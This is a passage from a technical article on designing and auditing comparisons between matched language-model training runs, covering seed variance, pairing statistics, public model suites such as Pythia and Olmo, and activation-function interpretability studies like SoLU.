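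Var(D̄) = (σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n.

If both standard deviations equal σ, this simplifies to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. Without correlation, it is 2σ²/n.

In a hypothetical example, the seed standard deviation is 4 points and the treated models score 6 points higher. With one uncorrelated pair, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 4²), or about 5.7 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, seeds alone would produce a gap of 6 points or more, in either direction, about 29% of the time. With five independent pairs, the standard error falls to 5.7/√5, or about 2.5 points, and the probability falls to about 2%.

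These probabilities assume that the researcher already knows the seed standard deviation. One pair can't provide it, because a single difference has no spread, and five pairs give only a rough estimate. Even if that estimate were exactly right, the standard correction for its uncertainty widens the 95% confidence interval to about 7 points on either side of the gap, which is just enough to include zero. Released sets of seeds such as PolyPythias can provide a better estimate if their training recipe is close enough to the researcher's own.

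### When sharing a seed helps

If a seed that raises one sibling's score also tends to raise the other's, part of the seed noise cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. If the siblings' scores have a correlation of 0.75 across seeds, the standard errors in the example halve, to 2.8 points for one pair and 1.3 for five pairs.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives an example of this with 3-billion-parameter models, some of which were briefly trained on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the models without this extra phase averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tasks. The extra phase raised those scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so the gain varied less than the baseline did. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the gain in the same models ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. Comparing matched models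 therefore gave a consistent estimate of the effect on the task average but left even the direction of the effect on BLiMP uncertain.

The clearest study of when pairing works, *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025), comes from outside language modelling. It compared runs with and without a universal basic income in an economic simulator where a government and households learn their policies. Over 22 shared seeds, outcomes in the two conditions correlated at between 0.68 and 0.99. Sharma tentatively suggests that the seed largely determined which kind of tax policy a run settled on, and the treatment then made smaller adjustments. Under the variance formula, pairing doesn't improve precision if the correlation is zero, and reduces it if the correlation is negative.

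Sibling language models need to share the same random events, such as starting weights and batch order, and using the same seed doesn't guarantee this. Two models with different activation functions can start from the same weights and see the same batches. But a new tokenizer splits text into different sequences and usually changes the size of the embedding matrix, so the same seed can produce unrelated starting weights and batches. Forks share the most because both models inherit the results of every random event before the split. Even then, small differences in floating-point arithmetic can make runs with identical seeds diverge, and *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) treats these differences as a separate source of variation.

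Even when the two models in each pair share a seed, researchers need several pairs with different seeds, because using the same seed for every pair mostly repeats one experiment.

### MultiBERTs and the Multi-Bootstrap

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released 25 BERT models trained with different starting weights and data orders, along with a statistical test called the Multi-Bootstrap. The paper demonstrated the test on gender bias in systems that identify whom a pronoun refers to. It measured bias as the correlation between a system's tendency to link an occupation with men or women and the actual gender balance of that occupation. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, so a study of a single model could have found either a weak or a strong one.

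The treatment was 50,000 more training steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. Applying it to a copy of each of the 25 models lowered the average bias score from 0.42 to 0.26. The treated copies also trained 2.5% longer than the originals.

To test whether this drop could be due to sampling chance, the Multi-Bootstrap randomly draws 25 seeds from the original 25 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. In a paired design, each draw uses the same seeds for both conditions. The method samples the test examples, here 60 occupations, in the same way and recomputes the average difference. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the results estimates the uncertainty, and the share with the wrong sign serves as a p-value, which was 0.001 here.

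Sellam and colleagues then asked whether training on the swapped text from the start would reduce bias further. Because the 25 new models had no counterparts among the forks, they drew seeds separately for each group. The bias score was 0.064 lower in the new models, with a p-value of 0.13. Ignoring either source of uncertainty would have made them too confident in this difference. The p-value would have been 0.005 if they had resampled only the seeds and treated the 60 occupations as fixed, and 0.053 if they had resampled only the occupations.

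### Thousands of neurons, one model per condition

Suppose the researcher in the invented example rates 10,000 neurons in each of two siblings and finds 40% interpretable in one and 34% in the other. If the researcher treats every neuron as an independent observation, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, and the gap looks far too large to be chance.

That calculation does show that these two models differ, but the treatment is only one possible reason. All the neurons in a model come from the same starting weights and the same sequence of batches, so there is still only one trained model per condition. With k neurons per model, a standard deviation of s between neurons, and no correlation between siblings, the variance is

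Var(D̄) = 2σ²/n + 2s²/(nk).

Rating more neurons reduces only the second term. In the example, the standard error is still 5.7 points with 10,000 neurons per model, and rating a million would hardly change it.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this mistake pseudoreplication. It recommends counting observations at the level where the experiment draws new random conditions, which for a trained model is the training run. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* follows this rule for language models and never counts prompts or sampled answers as extra runs. The number of training runs also limits studies in which people judge neurons without knowing which model they came from, such as the blinded ratings of SoLU models, because blinding removes bias from the judgments but doesn't increase the number of models.

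Similarity scores between pairs of models aren't independent, because each model appears in several pairs. Ten seeds form 45 pairs, for example, and each model appears in nine of them. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compared GPT models with human brain activity, using ten seeds for each of three training objectives. It estimated the uncertainty of its similarity scores by leaving out one whole model at a time, and it matched models by seed when testing for differences between objectives.

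### The untrained model as a second baseline

Repeated seeds can't show whether a measurement depends on training at all, but a comparison with untrained models can.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. For each SAE, a language model described what activated each of 100 dictionary entries, then used the description to judge which highlighted tokens had really activated the entry. In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores on this test and on common measures of how well the SAE reconstructed activations. Descriptions scored near chance when every occurrence of a token received a new random embedding, so the test could detect a lack of structure.

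A random network can score well because it still gives each token a consistent vector. An SAE can therefore find an entry that responds to "small" or "tasks", and such entries are easy to describe.

Dictionaries with similar average scores can still differ, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing beyond what random networks contain. They found that each entry's activity spread across more tokens in later layers of trained models, while entries in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The description scores also separated trained from random models better at 70 million parameters than at 6.9 billion, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear gap between trained and random models.

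The results also depend on how the random model is made. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than Pythia's starting weights did. It therefore makes sense to test both kinds of random copy for each matched sibling. Researchers can repeat the test with several random copies without further pretraining, but they should also vary the SAE's seed.

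*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) left the language model intact and froze part of the SAE at random values. Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but did significantly better in only 21 of 30 on a probing test and 20 of 30 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. Each condition had only three seeds, so some of the remaining comparisons may have missed real differences.

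## Which public model suites provide matched pairs, and what else differs within them?

Even when two sibling models differ more than models that vary only in random seed, a hidden difference in how the siblings were made may explain the gap. The table lists what varies and what stays the same in the main public suites, what their developers released, and the known mismatches.

| Suite | What varies | What stays the same | Released | Known mismatches |
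|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | Size, 70M to 12B parameters; standard or deduplicated corpus | Tokenizer, batch size, number of tokens; data order across sizes | Weights, 154 checkpoints per run, data and their order | Number of passes over the corpus; number format at 1B; wrong files at 2.8B |
| PolyPythias | Seed, ten per size, 14M to 410M | The rest of the recipe at each size | Weights, 154 checkpoints per run, data order for each seed | Starting weights and data order change together; unclear corpus for one 14M model |
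| MultiBERTs (Google) | Seed, 25 copies of BERT | Architecture, corpus, hyperparameters | Weights; checkpoints for five runs | Starting weights and data order change together |
| Olmo 2 (Ai2) | Size, 1B to 32B; post-training stage; late data order at 1B and 7B | All earlier training, for neighbouring stages | Weights, checkpoints, data, code | Later stages add training as well as changing its type |
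| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Size, 7B and 32B; post-training stage | As for Olmo 2 | Weights, checkpoints, data, larger data pools | As for Olmo 2; the 32B instruct model belongs to release 3.1 |
| DataDecide (Ai2) | 25 corpora; sizes from 4M to 1B; three seeds | Architecture and hyperparameters at each size | Weights, checkpoints, data | Below 1B, the extra seeds stop after a quarter of training |
| TokSuite | 14 tokenizers | Architecture, corpus, number of tokens | Weights | Embedding size; amount of text in the same number of tokens |
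| Deep Ignorance (EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute) | Filtering of text on dangerous biology | 6.9B architecture, number of tokens | Weights, checkpoints | Other text takes the place of what the filter removes |
| NVIDIA's 8B models | Transformer, Mamba-2 (which replaces attention with a running memory), or a hybrid | Corpus, approximate parameter count | Weights, training code | Number of layers and compute per token; private data |
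| Gemma 3 with Gemma Scope 2 (Google) | Base or instruct model; size, 270M to 27B | Pretraining, within a base–instruct pair | Final weights; sparse autoencoders for both members | Several post-training methods in one step; no data or intermediate checkpoints |

### Pythia

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia for studying how language models change during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes, each trained once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a deduplicated copy of it. Every run lasts 143,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, for a total of about 300 billion tokens. Each run saved 154 checkpoints: the starting weights, ten at doubling intervals from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps.

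EleutherAI also provides a tool that rebuilds the contents of every batch, so researchers can make their own forks. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% of training from a checkpoint, using the same text but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones.

All model sizes trained on the same corpus see the same batches in the same order, but they differ in more than size. The peak learning rate falls from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the two largest. Larger models aren't always deeper. The 410M model has 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads of 64 dimensions, while the 1B model has 16 layers, each with 8 heads of 256 dimensions. The 410M and 1.4B models are a better pair for studying attention heads, because they have the same number of layers and heads and differ mainly in width.

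The 1B model also differs from the other sizes in its number format. According to a copy of EleutherAI's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, its developers trained the other sizes in fp16 but used bf16 for the 1B model after its loss spiked in fp16. Both formats store a number in 16 bits, but bf16 covers a wider range with less precision. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) also reports a defective 1B checkpoint at step 116,000.

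All the models train on the same number of tokens, so different sizes finish at different stages of learning. The 70M model trains on over 4,000 tokens per parameter and the 12B model on about 25. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, the standard 160M model's accuracy fell from 36.8% at step 93,000 to 32.8% at the end of training, while the 12B model's rose from 68.4% to 70.5%. Differences between the final checkpoints of different sizes therefore partly reflect late deterioration in some small models.

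Pythia studies from early 2023 may have used different models from later studies, under similar names. EleutherAI retrained the whole suite and overwrote the first release on 31 March 2023, keeping the old models under names that contain "v0". In the first release, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of 4 million tokens and the others used 2 million. The learning rate fell to zero in the two largest models and to 10% of its peak in the rest. The retrained models all use batches of 2 million tokens and a final learning rate of 10% of the peak. EleutherAI also added the checkpoints before step 1,000 and switched to Flash Attention, a faster implementation of attention that does the same calculation with different rounding.

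EleutherAI reports in the *Pythia-6.9B* model card that it found no difference in benchmark performance between the two versions. This suggests that their abilities are similar, but a finding about a particular neuron or head in the old version still needs to be replicated in the new one. EleutherAI also changed how it counted parameters for the model names in January 2023, so the "1.3B" model in an older paper is now called the 1.4B model.

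The documentation for the smallest Pythia model is inconsistent. According to the changelog, EleutherAI added a 14M model in November 2023 and planned deduplicated versions for later. But according to EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* model card, that model was trained only on the deduplicated Pile and has no standard counterpart. The PolyPythias collection from van der Wal and colleagues lists the deduped model beside nine numbered 14M seeds. Researchers should confirm that all ten were trained on the same corpus before treating them as runs that differ only in seed.

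Other developers have started to fill gaps in the suite. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, released in 2026 by the Hugging Face user teys7007, is a new run with a checkpoint every 50 steps early in training. The original checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart, were too sparse to show when the model briefly does worse than chance at predicting which of two people a sentence will name next. In the new run, the low point came at step 2,850, but it may come at a slightly different step in the original.

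### The Olmo releases

Pythia has no assistant models, and its models are small and old by current standards. Ai2's Olmo models are the main open alternative. *OLMo* (2024) describes the first release, which consisted of two 7B models and a 1B model with more than 500 checkpoints, the corpus, the training logs and tools for rebuilding the data order. Ai2 trained one of the 7B models, the "twin", on different hardware with a slightly different batch size, so it is closer to a repeated run than to an experimental treatment.

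*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) continued this policy of releasing data, code and recipes along with the weights. The 7B version has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 wide. Its main pretraining phase is a single pass over about 4 trillion tokens, which avoids the uneven repetition that complicates Pythia. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) followed this phase through ten checkpoints, starting after the first billion tokens.

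Ai2 finished pretraining with a cooldown, a short phase in which the learning rate falls. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that the 1B and 7B releases each include three cooldown runs on different shuffles of the same 50 billion tokens, about 1% of the pretraining data. At each size, the three runs branch from the same checkpoint and differ only in the order of this late data. The differences between them give a good noise baseline for a treatment applied at the end of pretraining, but would greatly underestimate the noise between models trained separately from the first step.

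*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a longer sequence of training stages. The base model first trains on a 6-trillion-token mix, then on data chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and coding, and finally on long documents. Ai2 released the intermediate checkpoints, the exact tokens used at each stage, and the larger pools it drew them from. The first-stage pool alone contains 9 trillion tokens. With these pools, a researcher can build a different mix from the same sources and train a sibling on it.

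Both releases also include models from successive stages of post-training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the published sequence as a base model, one after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one after direct preference optimization (DPO), and a final model. Ai2 produces the final model with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Two neighbouring stages share all their earlier training, but they are more like parent and child than siblings. The DPO model is the SFT model with extra training, so a difference between them could come from the preference data, the DPO objective, or simply more updates. Separating these causes requires a control branch that continues supervised fine-tuning for just as long, like the fixed-depth branch that Dau and colleagues trained. The comparison also measures DPO's effect only after SFT, and its effect on a base model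 could be different.

The 7B and 32B base models both come from release 3, as do the 7B instruct models, but the 32B instruct models belong to release 3.1. A difference between the 7B and 32B instruct models may therefore reflect a revised post-training recipe as well as size.

### Pythia on the standard and the deduplicated Pile

The same-size Pythia pairs appear to isolate one choice. Both members have the same architecture, tokenizer, batch size and number of steps, and only one trains on text from which EleutherAI removed near-duplicate documents. But deduplication shrank the Pile from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion, while the length of training stayed at 300 billion:

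standard: 300 / 334 ≈ 0.90 passes

deduplicated: 300 / 207 ≈ 1.45 passes

The standard model therefore trains on about 90% of its corpus once, including any duplicates within it. The deduplicated model trains on its whole corpus once and then on about 45% of it again. At 2.1 million tokens per step, the second pass begins near step 98,700. From then on, the standard model has trained on some documents many times, while the deduplicated model is training on a random selection of documents for a second time.

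Suppose a researcher finds that the standard model has more neurons that respond to one memorised passage, such as a software licence. If the difference already exists at step 98,000, the second pass can't have caused it. If it appears or disappears only afterwards, the second pass is a plausible cause. But a checkpoint at step 98,000 isn't equivalent to a finished model, because the learning rate is still about 30% of its peak.

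The benchmark scores that Biderman and colleagues report allow a rough version of this test. They tested both copies of each model at step 93,000, shortly before the second pass, and again at the end. On LAMBADA, the deduplicated models led by an average of 1.9 percentage points at step 93,000 and 1.0 at the end, and the lead narrowed in six of the seven pairs. These figures exclude the 2.8B pair, for reasons given below. Repetition may have reduced the lead, but each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, each condition was run only once, and the deduplicated models had no comparably steady lead on the other tests. Biderman and colleagues concluded that deduplication brought no clear benefit and that the second pass did no visible harm.

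Even before step 98,700, the two models in a pair differ in more than duplication. The Pile's creators deliberately included some sources more than once, and removing the copies reduces those sources' share of the text, so any gap between the models may reflect the changed mixture as well as the reduced duplication. The models also see different batches at every step, so part of the gap is due to ordinary variation from data order. PolyPythias can help estimate that part for models up to 410M parameters, but no comparable set of seeds exists for the larger pairs.

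The starting weights, however, seem to be shared, at least at 2.8B. In a February 2026 post, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, William Li compared the weights of the two 2.8B models from the first release. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction, was 0.993 at step 1,000, far too high for weights drawn separately. By step 16,000 it had fallen to 0.48. The pair resembles a fork at step 0, but the models soon diverged, so their coordinates may no longer correspond.

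### The 2.8B pair

An audit of the recipe assumes that the files match their labels, but the 2.8B files did not. The first sign came when Lesci and colleagues left this size out of *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) because the checkpoints didn't seem to match the documented data order.

Kuditipudi and colleagues later found strong evidence that the 2.8B model labelled "deduplicated" had been trained on the standard Pile instead of the deduplicated version. Their test relies on the fact that language models tend to remember recent training text slightly better than earlier text. For a given corpus, they computed the probability the model assigns to each sequence in a sample of the training data and correlated it with the sequence's position in the training order. Because the developers shuffled the data, a model that never trained on that ordering should show no correlation.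 The "deduplicated" model's probabilities were correlated with the order of the standard Pile, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

Li tested this by retraining. He started from the published initial weights, trained on each version of the Pile, and measured which result came closer to the published checkpoints. In every set of runs that tried both versions, training on the standard Pile came slightly closer. In the best reproduction, the distance from the published weights was 2.36 for the standard Pile and 2.63 for the deduplicated one. For the 70M deduplicated model, which nobody suspected of a mix-up, training on the deduplicated Pile came closer. None of the 2.8B runs reproduced the weights exactly, because splitting each batch among fewer processors changes the rounding. Li called the evidence "convincing but not conclusive".

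The files for the standard 2.8B model had a separate fault. In one format, every checkpoint held the same weights, nearly identical to those of the final deduplicated model. In another, each checkpoint was a copy of the deduplicated model at the same step. A researcher who loaded both models in the pair could therefore have compared the deduplicated model with itself and concluded that deduplication has no effect on a network's internals. Li wrote that EleutherAI was repairing the files, so results at this size depend on when researchers downloaded them.

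In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) caught the fault before collecting data by computing a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) for every checkpoint and requiring all the hashes within a run to differ. This detects one file repeated across steps but would miss the step-by-step copies, which differ from one another, so a researcher also needs to compare hashes between siblings. Hashes can't show that a model was trained on the wrong corpus. Detecting that requires testing the weights against the data, which is possible only because EleutherAI released both.

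If Li is right, the mix-up also provides an accidental repeated run, because the current "deduplicated" model and the standard model from the first release trained on the same corpus. Their final weights had a cosine similarity of 0.46, hardly more than the 0.43 between the two first-release models, whose corpora were supposed to differ. So most of the distance between the weights in such a pair probably has little to do with the treatment.

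### Matching tokens, compute, parameters and loss

In the Pythia pairs, matching the number of tokens made the number of passes unequal. Many treatments force a similar choice. A common estimate of the compute needed for training is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If a treatment changes N, the siblings can have equal D or equal C, but not both.

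Siblings that differ in whether their activation function is gated usually differ in their number of neurons too. A standard feed-forward block of m neurons in a model of width d has two weight matrices and about 2dm parameters. A gated block with the same number of neurons has three matrices and about 3dm parameters, so developers usually cut the number of neurons to 2m/3 to keep the parameter count equal. If one sibling then has a larger share of interpretable neurons, the cause could be the activation function, the number of neurons, or both. Keeping m equal removes that problem but gives the gated block 50% more parameters and compute.

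A larger vocabulary has a similar effect. Going from 50,000 to 200,000 tokens in a model of width 2,048 adds about 307 million parameters to each embedding matrix, which is a large addition to a 1B model. Removing layers to compensate would also change the internals. A larger vocabulary also packs more text into each token, so two models trained on the same number of tokens are trained on different amounts of text.

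Researchers can also match on loss by comparing checkpoints that predict text equally well. This helps test whether a treatment changes the internals beyond speeding up learning. It doesn't measure the treatment's total effect, because faster learning is part of that effect. If the models use different tokenizers, the match has to use loss per byte of text, because their losses per token aren't comparable.

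When a suite includes many checkpoints, a researcher can compare two runs at equal tokens, equal compute and equal loss without training new models. A difference in internals that appears in all three comparisons is unlikely to result from how far each model had trained. The learning rate may still differ between the chosen checkpoints, because it depends on how much of the planned run remains.

### Hyperparameters, distillation and release dates

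Identical settings may also favour some Pythia models over others. EleutherAI trained every model with the same batch size, which is four to eight times the usual one for models below 1 billion parameters. It also ran attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel at every size, although developers generally avoid this below 6 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues chose consistency over the best performance at each size, and found that the models still scored as well as similar-sized models from another suite, OPT. Equal scores don't rule out an effect on the internals, so a trend across Pythia sizes could partly reflect how well the shared settings suit each size.

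The same problem affects comparisons of data. König and colleagues cite work in which changing other hyperparameters reversed conclusions about which training data are better. Researchers who can train new models should train both siblings at several learning rates and check whether the internal difference persists. For released models, the best available check is often a second suite trained with different settings.

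Models of different sizes in one family may have different training objectives. Google trained the 27B Gemma 2 model on ordinary next-token prediction, but used distillation to train the 9B and 2B models to match a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token. Meta made the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models by removing parts of the 8B Llama 3.1 model, then trained them using the outputs of the 8B and 70B models. If a researcher finds the same feature in the 1B and 8B models, the smaller one may have inherited it, so the match would be poor evidence that networks of different sizes learn the feature independently.

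Researchers often treat size within a family as a clean comparison. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026), for example, groups models by family and size to estimate the effect of scale with architecture, tokenizer and pretraining mixture held fixed. One of its families is Gemma 3, in which Google trained the 27B model on about seven times as many tokens as the 1B model. The extra training is part of what the larger model offers someone choosing which model to use, but it is a hidden difference in a study of how parameter count affects internals.

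Comparing successive releases is even riskier, because developers introduce several improvements together. Between Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, Ai2 changed the corpus, lengthened pretraining, added a long-context stage and restricted most attention layers to a window of nearby tokens. Any of these could cause a difference in attention patterns between the two.

### A checklist for auditing a pair

1. Compare the two configuration files line by line, including batch size, learning-rate schedule, number format and software version. Treat any undisclosed setting as a possible difference.
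2. Record the exact version of each download. Compare file hashes between checkpoints and between siblings, and the weights themselves if the hashes differ but the models behave suspiciously alike.
3. Work out how many tokens, how much text and how many passes over the corpus each member has had.
4. Decide which of tokens, compute, parameters and loss the question requires to be equal, and repeat the comparison under at least one other match.
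5. Find out where each member's weights came from: a random start, a shared checkpoint, an average of several runs, or a larger model. Check for distillation.
6. Ask whether the shared hyperparameters suit one member better.
7. Find a seed baseline from the same recipe, at the same size and stage of training.
8. Write down every difference that remains, and look for a checkpoint or a second suite in which the treatment is present and that difference is not.

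## Does the activation function decide how readable neurons are?

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a direction across several neurons. The features then interfere with one another, but this does little harm if they rarely occur together. An activation function that weakens widely spread features might therefore lead the network to learn a separate neuron for each feature. At the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues designed such a function and tested it with matched pairs of models (*Softmax Linear Units*, 2022).

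### SoLU

The usual activation function, GeLU, multiplies each neuron's input x by roughly sigmoid(1.7x), a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that input. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The softmax divides a fixed total of 1 among all the neurons in the layer, so they compete. With four neurons, for example:

SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)

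SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

Large values push small ones close to zero. A feature on one neuron keeps its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four shrinks to a quarter of its strength.

SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a LayerNorm directly after it, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. With this addition, each SoLU model performed like a baseline model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. Models with equal loss can still hold different information, however, and stitching experiments by Brown and colleagues suggested that GeLU models may hold information that SoLU models lack.

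The pairs ranged from 10 million to about 50 billion parameters, and the two models in each pair used the same hyperparameters. Elhage and colleagues rated neurons at five sizes, with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size, they picked 60 random neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the baseline, then judged them without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, the rater spent one or two minutes reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. A neuron counted as interpretable if one rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

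In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons was about 35% in the baseline and about 60% with SoLU. At 64 layers the increase was smaller, from 33% to 42%. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise.

### How much can 60 neurons show?

If p₁ and p₀ are the interpretable shares in the two models, the standard error of their difference is

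√(p₁(1 − p₁)/60 + p₀(1 − p₀)/60).

The 25-point gap between shares of 60% and 35% has a standard error of 8.8 percentage points, so it is about 2.8 standard errors. At 64 layers, the standard error is also 8.8 points, but the gap is only 9 points, or about one standard error. The ratings therefore don't establish that SoLU helped in the largest model.

They don't establish that it stopped helping either. Pooling the four smaller sizes gives a gap of 25 points, with a standard error of 4.4. This is 16 points more than the gap at 64 layers, but that difference has a standard error of 9.8 points. Elhage and colleagues describe a sharp transition around 50 billion parameters, but a drop of 1.6 standard errors is weak evidence for one.

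These calculations account only for chance in which neurons the raters saw. Each condition had one model per size, so we can't estimate directly from the ratings how much the share varies between seeds. Seed variation is a somewhat less likely explanation for the difference because SoLU scored higher by a similar amount in all four smaller pairs. If chance alone decided which sibling scored higher, SoLU would do so in all four pairs one time in 16.

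The three raters also disagreed about the size of the effect. One found about 20% of baseline neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, while the other two found about 40% and 60%. The first rater was apparently less willing to ignore weak activations. The measured increase was about twice as large for that rater as for the other two, although all three followed the same instructions.

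### What did the extra LayerNorm do?

The SoLU models differed from their siblings in both their activation function and the extra LayerNorm that followed it. To separate the two changes, Elhage and colleagues trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the other two models.

LayerNorm produced an estimated half of the gain at that size, but its true contribution could be close to nothing or close to the whole gain. The control model was only about 12 points from each of the others, with a standard error of about 9. The remaining combination, SoLU without LayerNorm, seemed much more interpretable in preliminary experiments, but the blinded rating did not include it.

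LayerNorm also makes the high ratings harder to interpret, because it can undo SoLU's suppression of spread-out features. SoLU shrinks (1, 1, 0, 0) to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). LayerNorm then turns this into (1, 1, −1, −1), the same output it would give for (37, 37, 0, 0). A weak pattern across several neurons can therefore reach the rest of the network at full strength if no single neuron dominates at that moment. Elhage and colleagues suspect that their models have some features that sit on individual neurons and are easy to see, and others that stay hidden in small activations until LayerNorm enlarges them.

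One of them checked this by hand-sorting about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, unrelated examples were much more common among the weak activations. The check was informal and not blinded, but it fits the idea that superposition survives in the activations the raters didn't look at.

Some of the gain may also come from the raters viewing activations before LayerNorm, rather than from anything the network learned. LayerNorm cancels any factor that all entries share, including the softmax denominator, so a network with SoLU and LayerNorm computes the same thing as one with x · exp(x) and LayerNorm. Before LayerNorm, the denominator is still present, and because it varies from token to token, it affects which passages rank among a neuron's strongest activations. Rating the same trained model with and without the denominator would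 measure this effect.

After publication, Elhage and colleagues lost confidence in the rating. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning throughout its range. Later experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to make strong activations clean, as SoLU does. Changing the strong activations that raters see can improve their ratings without making the whole neuron clearer.

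Elhage and colleagues also took the experiment as moderate evidence for superposition, because performance fell when SoLU suppressed features spread across many neurons and recovered when LayerNorm let them through again. But they had originally added LayerNorm hoping to fix the activations' scale and make training easier. If it also did that, performance would have recovered whether or not the network needed superposition.

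### Activation functions compared over several seeds

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) covered more of the seed variation that the SoLU study could not measure. Oskin trained 12-layer models on the GPT-2 small design, with eight seeds each for GeLU, sigmoid and softplus, a smooth function that always rises with its input. Oskin scored readability by using a neuron's weights to predict which tokens would activate it most, then measuring the overlap with the tokens that actually did, rather than by human rating. A score of 0 is chance and 100% is perfect.

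GeLU does badly on this test because its output doesn't always rise with its input. The output falls as the input increases towards about −0.75, and around 60% of the inputs in a trained model lie in that range. Within that range, tokens that the weights rank higher activate the neuron less. To isolate this problem, Oskin changed only the function used to compute the neurons' responses in a trained GeLU model. For the top eight tokens, agreement rose from about 67% with GeLU to about 96% with softplus and 99% with sigmoid.

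That calculation can't show what a network would learn if trained with another function, so Oskin also compared the trained siblings. Overlap for the top eight tokens was 59% with GeLU, 78% with sigmoid and 80% with softplus. For the top 256 tokens, it was 82% with both sigmoid and softplus but −10% with GeLU, which is worse than random guessing. Sigmoid and softplus models predicted text about as well as GeLU models, though they could be slightly less accurate.

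ReLU, which sets every negative input to zero, gave the highest overlap for the top eight tokens, but its models had about 10% worse perplexity (the exponential of the loss) than the others. They also scored 21–22% on LAMBADA, compared with 25–27% for GeLU. ReLU neurons responded to about 2.5 tokens each, compared with five to seven for sigmoid neurons, so they may be easier to read partly because each one does less.

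The failed runs support that suspicion. Three of the eight GeLU seeds trained badly, and all three scored higher on readability than the five good ones. Oskin excluded them for low quality before comparing readability. The same rule removed three sigmoid seeds but no softplus seeds.

Oskin introduces the siblings as differing only in the feed-forward unit, but all the models without GeLU also apply a sigmoid to the values in their attention heads. This doesn't affect the comparison of ReLU with sigmoid and softplus, because all three share the change. A gap between any of them and GeLU, however, could come partly from attention. The calculation on one trained GeLU model avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion.

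High overlap doesn't mean that a neuron has one meaning. A neuron that responds to "Paris" and "lemon" scores perfectly if its weights predict both words. Neurons with high overlap also aren't always easier to edit. Oskin tried to store a new association between two tokens in a single feed-forward neuron without raising the loss by more than 5%. This worked in 48% of attempts in the GeLU model and in none in the sigmoid, softplus or ReLU models. A sigmoid neuron's output is never zero, so the edited neuron promoted the new token everywhere. Adjusting other neurons in the layer to cancel this effect made some edits work.

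### Which share should a researcher count?

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) compared activation functions on a task simple enough to define "one meaning" exactly. The data fell into 25 clusters, each with its own rule for predicting a number, and the networks had one layer of 4,096 neurons. They called a neuron specialised if its weights pointed mainly at the features of one cluster, then checked whether more than half of the neuron's activation energy came from that cluster.

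Two of the functions, ReGLU and SwiGLU, are gated, meaning each neuron computes two weighted sums of the input, applies an activation function to one, and multiplies the result by the other. SwiGLU is common in current language models. The last two columns below come from multiplying the three-run averages that Abedsoltan and colleagues report.

| Activation | Active neurons | Specialised (of active) | Mainly one cluster (of specialised) | Both (of active) | Both (number) |
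|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% | about 400 |
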